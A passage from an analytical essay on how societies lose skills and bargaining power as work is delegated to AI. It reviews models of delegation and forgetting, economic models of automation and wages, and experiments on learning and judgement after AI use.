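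−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill therefore improves only if ln *N* is greater than α/β − 0.577. Suppose α is six times β for making a throwing club and eight times β for making a fishing net. Clubs will improve with at least 227 learners, but nets will need about 1,700. Henrich estimated that roughly 800 of 4,000 Tasmanians would have been learning any given skill, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not do that kind of work. With 800 learners, clubs would improve, but nets would get worse until people stopped making them.

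Henrich rejected the idea that Tasmanians had no use for such tools in their climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in similar or harsher conditions and hunted many of the same kinds of animals. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. But they were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

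Critics have attacked both the evidence and the model. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, note that bone points are the only artefact type Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on to make harder things, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

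The evidence that Tasmanians once fished may also be mistaken. *Reconsidering Evidence of Tasmanian Fishing* (Bassett 2004) attributes the fish bones to young seals that people butchered at a few sites. Henrich asked why seal bones continued after fish bones had stopped, but said his argument would hold even if Tasmanians had never fished, because that would be just as puzzling. It may be, but never acquiring a skill is not regression. According to Taylor's *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, there was never any archaeological evidence for another famous claim, that Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire.

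Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn largely from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, group size would make no difference. Six of eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes found that it had no effect on cultural complexity.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that even a little copying of the most skilled people is enough to preserve the model's threshold, though change will be slower. They add that the studies should have counted everyone who shares knowledge, including people in neighbouring groups. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups were better at preserving and improving skills. They say in an appendix that little in the theory depends on Tasmania. That may be true, but Tasmania is still weak evidence that a society can lose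 complex skills through isolation.

A better documented loss occurred in north-west Greenland. In the nineteenth century the Polar Inuit stopped making kayaks and bows and arrows, probably because an epidemic had killed the older people who knew how. They went without these tools for decades, until migrants from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them the lost skills.

Written records make such losses less likely but do not rule them out. In the 2000s the US government discovered that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who had worked on Fogbank had retired or left. Engineers took years to work out how to make it again.

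AI could reduce the number of people practising a skill without reducing the population. If automation cut the number of people who run power grids by hand from 5,000 to 200, *N* for that skill would fall by 96%. An AI tutor could compensate by helping people copy the skill more accurately, which would lower α. But if everybody learned from the same tutor, they might also make the same mistakes and try the same things, which would lower β. If the tutor halved both α and β, the number of learners needed to maintain the skill would not change.

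### When nobody is needed for anything

Each of these societies lost only some of its reasons to rely on people. Oil revenue replaced taxes, but oil states still needed soldiers and oil workers. Professional armies replaced conscripts but were still funded by taxpayers. If one kind of dependence can make up for the loss of another, removing one may do little harm while removing all of them would be disastrous. Nobody can use past cases to estimate the effect of removing them all, because every ruler so far has needed at least some people.

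Extrapolating from the oil states is risky for the same reason. The most reliant country in Ross's table is Brunei, whose fuel exports came to about 48% of national income, and a fully automated economy would rely far more heavily on AI. In Ross's model, each extra barrel did less harm the more a country already relied on oil. If AI followed the same curve, much of the political damage would come early. But there could also be a point beyond the range of his data at which rulers no longer had to fear anyone, and the damage would then suddenly get much worse.

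Many of the cases also come from the same upheavals, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. Most of the countries in the research on war and taxation fought in the same two world wars, and most of the oil states took over their oil within a few years of one another.

History is more useful for testing sweeping claims. Norway shows that people can keep control of a state with a great deal of oil money, and the Gulf's migrant workers show that a state can depend heavily on people without giving them any say. Both conclusions hold however closely AI resembles oil.

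Past losses were also local. Baffin Islanders could teach the Polar Inuit to build kayaks because they had kept building their own. If every country handed the same work to AI within a generation, there might be no neighbours who still knew how to do it.

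## Mathematical models of dependence and displacement

Mathematical models can describe an economy that needs no people, which has no historical precedent, but their conclusions depend on the assumptions the modellers choose. Researchers use some models to study whether people who delegate work to AI could still take it back. They use others to calculate how much the economy would lose if people stopped working, which is a rough measure of people's bargaining power.

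### A model of delegation and forgetting

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people's skill and their reliance on AI affect each other. Let *H* be human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete mastery), and let *D* be the share of work that people delegate. Capability changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*.

The first term represents learning. People learn only from work they do themselves, so the term includes 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The learning rate is *a*, and *e* is a small number (0.01) that lets people who have completely lost a skill begin to relearn it. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at the rate *b* and increases the more people delegate.

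Delegation changes too:

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*g*(*K* − *H*) + *sD*].

Here *K* is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more if the AI is better than they are, and *g* is how strongly they respond to the difference. Social pressure, *s*, makes each person delegate more when others do. The factor *D*(1 − *D*) makes delegation spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as new products often do.

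This system has two stable states. In one, people are fully capable and delegate nothing. As long as *K* is below 1, the AI is not quite as good as they are, so a little delegation soon falls back to zero. In the other, people have no capability and delegate everything. They get no practice, so they don't improve, and they have no reason to take work back from an AI that does it better.

A boundary separates the starting points that lead to full capability from those that lead to complete dependence. With *K* = 0.9 and the values Park and colleagues normally use (*a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.03, *g* = *s* = 0.5), people with a capability of about 0.96 who delegate about 6% of their work are on this boundary. If they delegated slightly more, they would become completely dependent. As AI improves, the boundary moves closer to the state of full capability, reaching it at *K* = 1. From then on, even a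 trace of delegation grows until people can do nothing for themselves. The paper's title alludes to the finding in ecology that a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both prey and predators.

### Fitting one number to one result

If people delegate everything, the learning term disappears and capability falls as exp(−*bt*). Park and colleagues use this formula to estimate *b* from studies in four fields. One study of doctors who perform colonoscopies found a 21% decline after 12 weeks with AI, which gives *b* = 0.02 a week, since exp(−0.02 × 12) = 0.79.

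The match is perfect because Park and colleagues chose *b* to produce it. They did the same in every field.

| Field | Reported loss | Time with the tool | *b* chosen to match | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 17% |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 21% |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 30% |
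| Flying with an autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 38% |

Each row has one observation and one adjustable number, so no result could have contradicted the formula. A straight line that fell by 1.75 percentage points a week would fit the colonoscopy result just as well. After 24 weeks, the line would give a loss of 42% and the formula 38%, so a second measurement then could help distinguish them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fits of this kind have no degrees of freedom. They see some value in one formula fitting results from four fields, but almost any curve with an adjustable slope would fit them too.

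Some of the reported losses are also rough conversions. The 38% for aviation is the share of pilots who failed a test, but Park and colleagues treat it as the average pilot's loss of skill. They also get their factor of about 25 between the rates by dividing a rate per session by a rate per month.

A larger problem is that the calibration uses only the forgetting term, not the learning term and delegation equation that produce the two stable states and the ridge. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their rates of decay, but that the threshold is still a hypothesis.

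### Is there a tipping point at 0.85?

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness, and report that human capability collapses once AI capability (*K*) passes about 0.85. Average human capability ended above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 when *K* was 0.90 and 0.045 when *K* was 0.95.

In the equations alone, the tipping point is at 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference from 0.85 to random fluctuations, which push some of the simulated people over the ridge early. The figure of 0.85 also depends partly on how skilled people are when the AI arrives and how much they already delegate. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their work. From there, delegation in the equations grows at first whenever *K* is above 0.7. Park and colleagues report that when the equations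 start instead from a capability of 0.95 and only 2% delegation, people stay near full capability until *K* reaches 1.

Park and colleagues measure the capability of real AI by dividing its scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by those of human experts. The average ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. These models and tests are now badly out of date, and because the ratio cannot exceed 1, it could not reflect most of the progress since. There is also no reason why 0.86 on these tests should correspond to 0.86 in a simulation whose average person starts at 0.8.

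Taken literally, these ratios would mean that AI passed the tipping point in 2023. But people do not always delegate to a better machine. Chess players, for example, still practise. The delegation equation leaves out enjoyment, pride and rules that require people to do the work themselves.

The most ambitious test in the paper uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. With three adjustable numbers, the capability equation accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But Park and colleagues had no data on how much schoolwork pupils delegated, so they used the share of people in each country who were online instead. The fitted equation does not contain *K*, so the result is not evidence for a threshold in AI capability. The last scores are from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

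Anything else that spread at the same pace as the internet might fit equally well, and Park and colleagues accept that they cannot establish the cause. The equation describes how scores change, so each country's curve presumably starts from that country's own first score. If so, much of the close fit comes from Finland starting far ahead of Indonesia and staying there.

### Would a day a week without AI be enough?

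Park and colleagues recommend that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, which they say preserves 92% more capability. In their simulation with *K* = 0.9, this practice did raise final capability by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, but people who started at 0.8 still lost most of their skill. Reaching 0.5, which they treat as the level needed for resilience, required doing 40% of tasks without AI.

The equations are harsher than the simulation. Suppose people do a share *p* of their work unaided and delegate the rest. Apart from the trickle of relearning that *e* provides, they keep some skill only if

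*ap* > *b*(1 − *p*).

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.03, *p* has to be more than 37.5%, so one day a week would not be enough. The simulation probably gives a better result because it assumes that AI can do only 70% of tasks, which leaves people some practice. If people learned twice as fast, 23% would be enough. The amount of practice needed depends heavily on the learning rate, which Park and colleagues did not measure in any of their four fields.

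In simulations of AI breakdowns, people's final capability was 0.127 with an AI that never failed and 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure forced them to practise. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators of automatic systems lose their skills when they rarely have to step in. Planned practice would provide the same benefit without the accidents that failures can cause.

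The claim that dependence is practically irreversible does not follow from the equations. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. But if people with no capability at all stopped delegating, they would learn slowly at first and then faster, and the capability equation gives about 92 steps for them to get halfway to mastery. Forgetting 95% of a skill takes about 100 steps. (The paper itself gives a recovery time of 2,000 steps in one place and 78 in another.)

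People stay in the dependent state because, under the delegation equation, nobody takes work back from a better AI. This is dependence rather than lock-in, because a law or a collective decision to stop delegating would start the recovery. The model does not include how hard it would be for people to get by during the 92 steps of that recovery.

Park and colleagues also consider the reply that people could use the time they save to learn something else, as Darwin did. In a version of the model with two skills, total capability rose slightly if AI was good at only one of them, but both skills collapsed once AI was good at both. This result supports the worry about general AI, but it depends on the same delegation equation, so it would not apply to a person who practised for pleasure.

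### A race between machines and automation

Economists have also modelled how long the economy would depend on people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) gave an early account of what might happen to wages as AI approached the ability to do every task. They assume that production requires many different tasks, none of which is a good substitute for another. In their model, machines can do the simpler tasks and become able to do more complex ones over time.

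In this model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Building more machines raises wages, because more output from the automated tasks makes the human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of machines.

Wages can fall sharply well before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh's model economy starts with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, and a unit of either gets the same amount done on an automated task. People therefore supply 1/5.6, or about 18%, of the total capacity for work. If the amount of machinery stayed the same and automation reached 82% of tasks, the remaining tasks would no longer need all the workers. Some would have to compete directly with machines, which would pull everyone's wage down to the return on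 a unit of machinery. With the paper's starting values, the wage would fall from about 1.4 to 0.5.

Korinek and Suh simulated several scenarios for automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at about 2% a year indefinitely. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. Wages also collapse after a sudden burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, but they start growing again around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make labour scarce again. Workers do worse if minerals or land are scarce. When such a resource accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow.

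The dates came from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, made in 2023, and even then the simulations were only illustrations. A more durable finding is that people could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for humans, even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh, who give priests and judges as examples, discuss this as a way to support wages. A society that kept human judges would also keep people in positions where they could refuse an order.

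### Labour's share can vanish without wages collapsing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages. It assumes that computing power keeps growing and that, with enough of it, AI can eventually do every kind of work. It distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as crafts and live entertainment. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

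In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *L*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *L* is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from each unit. A worker earns the value of the computing power that he or she saves. That value does not fall to zero, because computing power always has other uses. But it stops growing, while *Q* does not, so labour's share of income, *L*/(*Q* + *L*), shrinks towards nothing.

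Suppose *A* is 1, *L* is 100, and computing power grows by 10% a year. The last column of the table shows how long that growth would take to make up for the lost output if every worker went on strike permanently.

| Computing power | Total income | Total wages | Labour's share | Time to make up for a permanent general strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 7 years |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 13 months |
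| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 5 to 6 weeks |

Total income rises fiftyfold while workers' wages stay the same. Yet a strike that would once have been a disaster becomes an inconvenience that employers could wait out, so workers can no longer get much by refusing to work. As Restrepo puts it, "we would not be missed." Anyone who judged workers' position by their wages would overlook this loss of bargaining power. A government would also have less and less to lose by ignoring them.

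Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient market they must earn at least that much outside it. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's model, in which workers lose almost two thirds of their wages, because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, people without any machines would earn 0.5, the same level to which wages collapse. Workers could therefore end up much poorer than they are today even if Restrepo's result holds.

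Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same point in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. They argue that workers who would gain from a move from no automation to full automation might not gain if the move starts from today's partial automation. They also doubt that labour and computing power are the only inputs that matter. The zone without AI would need land and energy, and its members might have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

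Their most important objection is political. Restrepo assumes that people receive the value of what they contribute, which requires competitive markets and enforced contracts. Thompson and colleagues warn that if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they might change how the economy distributes income. In the last row of the table, the owners receive 99% of income, so the wages in that row are safe only if the owners cannot change that distribution.

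### One task that machines cannot do

Labour's share of income is an imperfect measure of bargaining power, as Iran's oil strikers showed. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how much difference one such group could make. Suppose that some essential physical task remains impossible to automate, and that output depends on mental work *M* and physical work *P* according to

*Y* = *AM*^0.7 *P*^0.3.

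Even if computers expand *M* without limit, labour always receives 30% of income. If everyone who does the physical work stops, *P* and output both fall to zero, however many computers there are. People keep both their income and their ability to halt the economy because human work multiplies everything else in this model, whereas in Restrepo's formula it is added to the total.

This protection lasts only as long as machines cannot do the task. It may also help the public much less than it helps the people who do the task. Restrepo expects that during the transition, workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do will earn large temporary premiums while others suddenly lose income. A few thousand irreplaceable technicians might equally use their position to help everyone else or to raise their own pay.

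*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI's work will be the lasting bottleneck. If companies expand the use of AI agents faster than people can verify the results, some of the apparent output will be worthless or harmful. It argues that people will therefore remain necessary for setting aims, checking work and accepting liability. This is plausible where mistakes are hard to detect and somebody has to answer for them, but less convincing where another AI system can check the work more cheaply. Companies might also neglect checking because the harm from their mistakes falls on other people, in which case society would need human checkers but few firms would pay for them.

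### When jobs go gradually and when they go at once

Restrepo expects wages to change smoothly if a shortage of computing power delays automation, and abruptly if the wait for new AI abilities delays it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) adds competition between firms as another cause of sudden change. Its model separates competence (how well a worker or AI does a task) from coordination (how well it works with others).

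How well a firm's members coordinate limits how large it can usefully become. In Imas and colleagues' main example, a firm whose members have an average coordination of *c* does best with 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 members, which is six when *c* is 0.75 and about 43 when *c* is 0.96. When *c* is 1 or more, there is no limit on useful size, and in a large enough market a single AI firm would end up producing almost everything. An estimate they cite puts *c* for today's teams of AI agents between 0.48 and 0.68, although it does not count the value of finishing a job sooner.

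People can be worth employing even if an AI is better than each of them. For example, coders might score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers have the reverse scores. Each firm needs both skills, and Imas and colleagues measure its competence by the harmonic mean, an average that penalises weaknesses. A coder or a writer working alone scores 1.8, but a balanced team scores 5. An AI that scores 3 at both tasks would outperform each individual but not the team. Tests that compare AI with one expert at a time, including those Park and colleagues use to measure *K*, can therefore exaggerate how close people are to being replaceable.

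How suddenly people lose their jobs depends on whether they work in the same firms as AI or in separate ones. In one example, people and AI work together in a firm, and AI's score at both coding and writing rises from 3 to 3.4. As the firm adjusts its mix of people and AI, the number of human coders and writers falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another example, people and AI work in separate firms. AI scores 4 at both tasks and gradually gets better at coordination. All twelve human coders and writers keep their jobs until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point AI-only firms can undercut human firms even if people accept the lowest wage they would work for, and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

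Imas and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Mixing people and AI is worthwhile when they have complementary strengths, and in that case a small improvement in AI changes the best mix only slightly. When mixing is not worthwhile, human firms compete with AI firms, and the cheaper kind displaces the other completely.

Wages may be an earlier sign of displacement than employment. Suppose that each person in a human firm produces 10 units and would not work for less than 1, while a copy of an AI costs 1 to run. If AI firms are already operating alongside human ones, competition sets the human wage at 10 divided by the number of units each AI copy produces. The wage is 2 when a copy produces 5 units and 1.25 when it produces 8. Everyone still has a job until a copy produces more than 10 units, when the wage falls below 1 and nobody will work. A government that watched only the unemployment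 rate would see no problem until that point, and by then a strike would be too late.

Gradual job losses hinder collective protest in a different way. If a firm sheds one worker a month, its workers never all have a reason to protest at the same time, and those who remain may hope to keep their jobs. Sudden displacement would give many people the same grievance at once, but by then a strike would be useless.

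Imas and colleagues stress that these are model outcomes, not forecasts. Real firms have contracts, regulators and customers who are slow to switch, which would soften a sudden change. The model's twelve workers also have only two skills and nowhere else to use them. But economists could look for the distinction between mixed and separate firms in data, and Imas and colleagues recommend tracking how much companies spend on staff and on AI.

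Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, and Imas and colleagues treat human skill as fixed, whereas Park and colleagues leave out wages and firms. Skill loss and displacement could make each other worse. If workers who had trained with AI's help produced 9 units instead of 10, AI firms would displace them as soon as a copy of the AI produced 9. People who had lost their jobs would stop practising, and a plan that relied on them to check AI's work would have fewer competent checkers each year.

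## Experiments on ability after using AI

Park and colleagues' equations assume that people learn only from work they do themselves. Researchers can test this over short periods by randomly choosing who may use AI, then taking it away and giving everyone the same test. Because access is random, a large difference in scores is unlikely to come from existing differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. Most participants in these trials were learning something new, and most trials lasted between 15 minutes and a few weeks.

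### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group worked from textbooks and notes, another used GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor. Both tools ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor withheld the answers and gave hints designed by teachers.

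According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with GPT Base solved 48% more of the practice problems than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On a subsequent exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The loss was about five marks out of 100, and the control group averaged only about 30.

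Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so got less practice at finding answers themselves. The hints prevented most of this harm, but the large improvement in practice scores did not carry over to the exam. The students were learning new topics from that term's curriculum, so they had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one. Park and colleagues nevertheless used the 17% to estimate how fast people forget what they already know.

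Other trials have found the same gap between assisted and unassisted work. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports on 153 students in a course on mathematical proof, 75 of whom got an AI support system earlier than the rest. Those 75 scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 69.95, against 71.52 for the students who had to wait, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also describe a trial with 69 children learning to program. An AI assistant raised the children's performance by 1.67 standard deviations while they had it, but made no detectable difference on the first test without it. Teachers who saw only the assisted work in these trials would have overestimated what their students had learned.

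### How programmers used their assistant

Adults learning on the job may face the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, paid 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half of the 52 were given an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solutions. Everyone spent at most 35 minutes on the tasks, then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

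The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, which could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise code that an AI has written. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them this skill.

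Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
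| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The programmers who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

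Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using AI avoid this problem, and Contractor and Reyes found six of them. In four, learners steered away from simply collecting answers scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than others with the same tool. In the fifth, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores, although similar advice had worked in one of the first four. How people use AI therefore probably affects what they learn, but advice alone may not change how they use it enough to matter.

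Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents. Some participants spent several minutes working out what to ask the chat assistant, which made them think about the task. An agent that completes a task from a single instruction would leave them less to think about.

### Brain activity during essay writing

An experiment on essay writing attracted so much publicity that Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote 20-minute essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

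The ChatGPT group had the weakest neural connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays. *PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, adds that they had trouble recalling what they had written.

Those results concern people who were using ChatGPT at the time, and people can be expected to think less about a task while a tool helps them, as they do with arithmetic when using a calculator. The fourth session is more relevant to lasting ability. In it, people who had written with ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged than people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call this effect "cognitive debt".

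Only 18 people came to that session, about nine in each group, so a few unusual individuals could have produced the result. The former ChatGPT users had also missed three sessions of practice at writing such essays alone, and the experiment ended before anyone could see whether they would catch up. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results, and question whether other researchers could reproduce the analysis. The experiment justifies a larger one, but it is very weak evidence that ChatGPT damages anyone's ability to write.

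### Giving up sooner

People who lose access to AI may also try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Some participants worked on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it would give them the answer if they asked. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem.

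| Task | People analysed | Correct without AI (AI group / control group) | Skipped (AI group / control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, after a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, which left the AI group with more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest without AI. The difference in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

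Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved. After watching an AI do fractions instantly, a person might reasonably decline to do three more by hand for no extra pay, but still make an effort at work or in an exam. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people think a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. If so, each use of AI would make the next more tempting. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

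The harm in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. But people who had the AI and said they had not used it solved 89%, while the control group, which also worked without AI, solved 77%. This gap suggests that the people who chose each approach differed to begin with, even though their pretest scores were similar.

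In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants asked a simulated assistant for help more often when each request cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though this could be partly because weaker players needed more help.

### Accepting wrong answers

People can contest an AI's decisions only if they notice when it is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if five machines make five parts in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 parts? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants could consult an AI, and the researchers controlled whether its answer was right.

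Participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. By those figures, access to the AI would raise a person's average score if the AI was right more than about 38% of the time. Trusting a good AI can therefore be sensible even for someone who misses most of its mistakes, unless a single mistake could be disastrous.

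In one experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a small bonus and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the AI's faulty advice, while the others rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Outside a laboratory, people often learn of a mistake months later or never.

AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They chose difficult questions that the AI would get wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. With AI available, almost nobody declined. Participants gave correct answers about a third as often as people without AI, but were nearly twice as confident. This happened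 even when the advice appeared on screen unrequested. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors helped, but people still declined far less often than without AI.

Because the researchers selected questions that the AI got wrong, these results cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. They also concern what people do while using AI, which may not affect their judgement afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that followed people for several weeks as they checked claims. AI immediately made them more accurate, but over the weeks their accuracy before using it in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using it fell. If larger studies confirmed this decline, it would be troubling, because people who use AI to check claims would be getting worse at checking the AI itself.

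### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes found in an experiment that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half of the students could use AI. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations.

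Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of that gain, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules by looking things up during the test. In a second test a week later, proctors saw no violations and no student admitted to any. The AI group scored 3.9 points higher on that test, or 0.21 standard deviations. If AI made no real difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting gain is suggestive rather than strong.

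The advantage seems to have come from reading and asking questions. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it finding and reading information. Seven students used AI only to do the work for them. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the difference was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. Seven people are too few to establish much, though the pattern resembles what Shen and Tamkin saw among programmers.

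The experiment also held study time roughly constant, which schools cannot do. Students with AI at home may finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary students in which the loss of exam marks was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI scored just as well.

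Across 14 other randomised trials with students, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests without AI, with a margin from 0.08 to 0.29. The loss in Bastani's trial was the same size as this average gain. Some of the trials took place in ordinary schools. Practice with a chatbot raised the English scores of 759 Nigerian students by 0.24 standard deviations, and lessons with Google's Gemini raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 after eight weeks. Others found no gain. In a Munich trial of 275 programming students, those who used ChatGPT or a purpose-built tutor learned no more than those without AI, although both tools improved students' work during the exercise.

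AI can also compare well with human teaching. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites a trial in which physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an interactive class. The paper says the trial was too short to show whether the students would remember what they learned.

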